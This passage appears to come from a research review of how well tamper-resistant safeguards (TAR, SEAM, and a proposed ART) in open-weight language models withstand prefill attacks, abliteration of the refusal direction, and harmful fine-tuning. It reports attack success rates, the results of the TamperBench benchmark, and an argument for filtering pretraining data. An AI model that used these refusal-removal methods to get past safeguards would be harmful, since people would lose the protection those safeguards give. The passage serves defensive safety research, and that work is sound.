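The prefill raised the success rate on the protected models by four to nine points, except for TAR on HarmBench, where it had no effect. This is weak evidence that the protected models resist prefill attacks, because the same prefill raised the rate on the unprotected model by only four to seven points. In another study, a prefill that restated the request worked about 75% of the time on ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, but these experiments did not include a similar prefill on SEAM or TAR.

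TAR seems to resist abliteration better than SEAM, but how much better is uncertain. The latest version of the paper, dated October 6, 2026, still gives two figures for the full search of 96 settings on HarmBench, 33% in the main comparison and 77% in two later tables on the number of tries. The higher figure is more plausible because, in those later tables, 20 randomly chosen settings succeeded on 66% of the HarmBench requests, and searching all 96 can't do worse than searching 20 of them. On AdvBench, the two figures are 62% and 68%. For SEAM on the smallest Llama model, the paper gives abliteration rates of 23%, 38% and 43% in different places.

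In a later experiment on BeaverTails, the team used a different judge model and a separate set of requests, and abliteration succeeded on 83% of requests against TAR, compared with 26% in the table. For the unprotected model, the rate rose only from 85% to 99%. The paper doesn't separate the effect of the judge from that of the requests. The claim that TAR cuts abliteration's success rate to about 26% therefore depends on one judge and one set of requests.

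A single abliteration setting that the team picked in advance, using other requests, gives a fairer estimate. Against TAR, it succeeded on 6% of BeaverTails requests, hardly more than asking plainly, and on 30% of AdvBench and 40% of HarmBench requests. Against SEAM, it succeeded on 84% of AdvBench requests but only 8% of HarmBench requests. Trying five settings raised the HarmBench figure to 90%, and an attacker with the weights can easily do that, so the 8% result isn't very reassuring.

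### Model size and model family

Kuo and colleagues repeated the BeaverTails test on smaller Llama models.

| Model size | SEAM: prefill | SEAM: abliteration | SEAM: both | TAR: prefill | TAR: abliteration | TAR: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 14% | 38% | 61% | 3% | 16% | 11% |
| 3 billion | 20% | 41% | 80% | 3% | 22% | 13% |
| 8 billion | 6% | 73% | 73% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

On unprotected models and those protected with SEAM, the prefill worked better on the two smaller sizes than on the largest. Combining it with abliteration also helped most at those two sizes. Against the middle-sized SEAM model, for example, abliteration alone succeeded on 41% of requests and the combination on 80%. Against the middle-sized model protected with TAR, the combination was less successful than abliteration alone.

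Abliteration got more answers out of the largest model than out of the smaller two. The search covers every layer, so it tries more settings on models with more layers. These extra tries can't be the whole explanation, because the largest model was also the most vulnerable when the team tried only 20 random settings on each size. The models also differ in more than size, since the largest is from the Llama 3.1 release and the smaller two are from Llama 3.2.

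Results differed even more between model families. On models with one to two billion parameters, abliteration succeeded against TAR 16% of the time on Llama, 26% on Qwen and 76% on Gemma. TAR's resistance to abliteration on Llama does not seem to carry over to Gemma.

Qwen was the clearest case of a safeguard that protects only the start of an answer. With SEAM, it gave harmful answers to 1% of plain requests, compared with 30% for the unprotected model. The generic prefill raised the rate with SEAM to 34%, slightly above the unprotected model's 27% with the same prefill. SEAM's training had therefore made Qwen reliably open with a refusal but did not protect it once a prefill replaced that opening, as the idea of shallow safety alignment would predict.

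### What the safeguards cost

TAR reduced the model's general ability more than SEAM did. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAR lowered the MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%, while SEAM lowered it to 63.0%. Refusals of harmless instructions rose from 0.1% to 2.4% with TAR and 2.6% with SEAM. On the one-billion-parameter model, TAR wrongly refused 5.4% of harmless instructions, and its answers matched the reference answers noticeably less well.

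This loss makes TAR's low attack rates harder to interpret. A judge is less likely to call a badly written answer harmful, so some of TAR's apparent robustness may come from the model writing worse answers. Kuo and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that a model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in order to refuse. They plotted the models' activations after abliteration and found that TAR kept the two kinds of request further apart than SEAM did, and SEAM further apart than the unprotected model. Models with greater separation had lower attack rates.

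The plots don't fully support them, because some harmful requests in the unprotected model had moved among the harmless ones and the model still refused those requests. Zhao and colleagues' work on separate signals for harm and refusal also suggests that a model can recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway.

### Training against abliteration

Since TAR works by simulating the attack it is meant to stop, Kuo and colleagues tried the same approach with abliteration. Their *abliteration-resistant tuning* (ART) computes a refusal direction at every layer, finds the layer where removing it makes harmful answers most likely, and trains against that version of the model. With θ̃ for the abliterated weights, the loss is

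−log( CE(θ̃, harmful answers) + ε ) + 2 × CE(θ, harmless answers)

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is high if the model finds a text unlikely, and ε is a small constant. The first term falls as the abliterated model becomes worse at producing harmful text. The second keeps the original model good at harmless text. As in TAR, the program computes the gradient of the first term at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

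ART doesn't train the model on any refusals, because the team found that including them made the model refuse more harmless requests.

The table shows results on the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, before and after 200 steps of ART. The last column gives refusals of harmless instructions.

| Existing safeguard | Prefill | Abliteration | Both | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% → 5% | 93% → 49% | 96% → 67% | 0% → 11% |
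| SEAM | 16% → 2% | 80% → 64% | 76% → 68% | 3% → 9% |
| TAR | 4% → 1% | 76% → 55% | 66% → 56% | 13.5% → 5% |

On the plain model, ART nearly halved the success rate of abliteration, though about half of the attacks still worked. It also made the generic prefill less successful, although ART's training never included one. However, the plain model with ART refused one harmless instruction in nine, which would annoy its users. On TAR, ART reduced wrongful refusals, and the paper doesn't explain why.

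ART did nothing against fine-tuning. The next test used Llama-3.1-8B, a fine-tuning dataset that was one-tenth harmful, and the second judge, which gives higher rates.

| Training on Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning attack | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

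Each kind of training helped mainly against the attack it simulated. Combining TAR with ART gave the best result against fine-tuning, but two-thirds of abliteration attacks still succeeded, about the same as with ART alone. SEAM barely changed the success of this fine-tuning attack, which is surprising for a defence designed to stop it. A dataset that is nine-tenths harmless may not push the weights far enough in the harmful direction to trigger the collapse. The team's version of SEAM may also be weaker than the original, since they used different training data and four times as many steps.

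Nobody has tested ART against an attacker who knows about it. Its training simulates abliteration of one layer at a time, using a direction computed by averaging, and the tests used the same method. Piras and colleagues showed that pushing activations past the refusal boundary breaks models where simply removing the refusal direction fails. Removing several directions also worked better than removing one on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. An attacker could try either method on a model trained with ART.

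### Stronger fine-tuning attacks

If these safeguards at least stopped fine-tuning, a developer might accept some weakness elsewhere and cover it with other training. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *TamperBench*, a benchmark with a shared set of attacks and scores. They had noticed that developers of defences each used their own attacks and measures, so nobody could compare the results. They cite a review which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best defences resist several hundred.

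The benchmark has nine attacks. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, as a careless developer might. Six use harmful data, including the jailbreak-tuning methods of Murphy and colleagues and fine-tuning in other languages. The ninth disturbs the token embeddings. For each model and attack, the program tries 40 combinations of settings and keeps the one that produces the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth. The limit excludes attacks that damage the model so much that it would be little use to an attacker. Without it, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut the score from 59% to 18%.

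All 21 models in the first experiment, including five with published defences, scored above 0.74 out of 1 on StrongREJECT under at least one attack. Jailbreak-tuning with text that exploits the model's tendency to be helpful was the most effective attack on 14 of them, which fits what Murphy and colleagues found on commercial models. The embedding attack was comparatively weak against models with seven to eight billion parameters.

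Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models with eight billion parameters. One was TAR. Another was SDD, which, like SEAM, is meant to make a model perform badly after harmful fine-tuning.

| Defence | Average score after harmful attacks | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended model on two of the three models | Not the main problem |
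| CTRL, T-Vaccine | 0.70 or higher | MMLU-Pro on Llama fell from about 0.4 to under 0.1 |
| TAR | 0.79, down from 0.85, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct; no effect on the other two | Large loss in the version its developers released |

The TAR model that Tamirisa's team released did somewhat better. Its worst score after tampering was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, and its average from a second automatic scorer was 0.41, compared with 0.76. But before any attack, it answered only 18% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of its answers lost marks for being in the wrong format, but it still got only 24% when another language model graded the answers more generously.

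The defences gave some protection against a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps with 2% of the data harmful. After their settings were tuned against this attack, Booster cut the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and a version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, all of these models scored at least 0.82. So a safeguard of this kind may prevent accidental damage, or stop a customer who slips a few harmful examples into a large dataset, but someone with the weights and a little more time can still get past it.

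In the benchmark, tamper-resistant training usually fails against strong fine-tuning. The benchmark doesn't include prefilling, abliteration or the SEAM defence. Kuo and colleagues found that tamper-resistant training also often fails against an attack that needs no fine-tuning.

### Relearning and eliciting

Kuo and colleagues think TAR and SEAM protect against the wrong thing, since safety training leaves a model's harmful knowledge in place. These defences obstruct attempts to train harmful behaviour into the model, on the assumption that an attacker has to add it. If the knowledge is already there, an attacker only has to get past the refusal, and abliteration and prefilling do that without any training for the defences to obstruct.

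The success of abliteration is good evidence for the first half of this argument. The attacker computes the refusal direction from lists of requests, not from harmful answers, so any harmful content that comes out afterwards must have been in the model. In Che and colleagues' experiments, a single step of fine-tuning brought back most of the suppressed biology knowledge, which supports the same conclusion. Some caution is needed because the judges look for harmful answers, not correct ones, so a model with no real expertise could produce confident nonsense about a weapon and still count as broken.

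The second half of the argument applies less well to safeguards that target knowledge. TAR's biology version aims to leave the model unable to answer, even after fine-tuning, and it held accuracy to 35.2% on average. Removing the refusal direction from such a model might achieve nothing, because refusals aren't what stops it from answering. Kuo and colleagues tested only the refusal version, so their results are little evidence about the biology version. Testing it would be simple, and a low score after abliteration would support suppressing knowledge.

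A more direct way to remove the knowledge is never to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filter a model's *pretraining data*, the text from which it first learns language, and argue that this builds tamper resistance into open-weight models. By the reasoning of Kuo's team, filtering should work better than TAR or SEAM against the simple attacks. A prefill or an abliteration can stop a filtered model from refusing a question about a pathogen, but the model lacks the knowledge to give a specific answer. An attacker who fine-tunes it has to supply the missing material and train long enough for the model to learn it, which takes much more work than removing a refusal.

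Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt, so an attacker who finds a dangerous document can paste it in and ask for a summary, an explanation or help with a step that went wrong. This requires no tampering if the model's refusals fail, and abliteration can remove refusals that hold. The attacker still has to find the document, because the filtered model can't supply its contents. That may be a small obstacle for a skilled person with access to the literature, but it is a bigger one for a novice who wouldn't know what to look for. Tools that let the model search the web would reduce it for both.

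Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. A developer can leave out specialised papers on pathogens without much loss to the rest of the model, but writing a fraudulent email or a piece of malware takes mostly the same knowledge as writing ordinary emails and programs. For those requests, refusal is still the main safeguard in an open-weight model, and abliteration removes it. Hossain and colleagues did not test defences that rely on the model lacking knowledge, although they say that their benchmark can. A much more informative test than the success rates available now would put filtered models, TAR's knowledge version and ordinary refusal training through the same prefills, abliteration and fine-tuning, and check whether the answers were correct.
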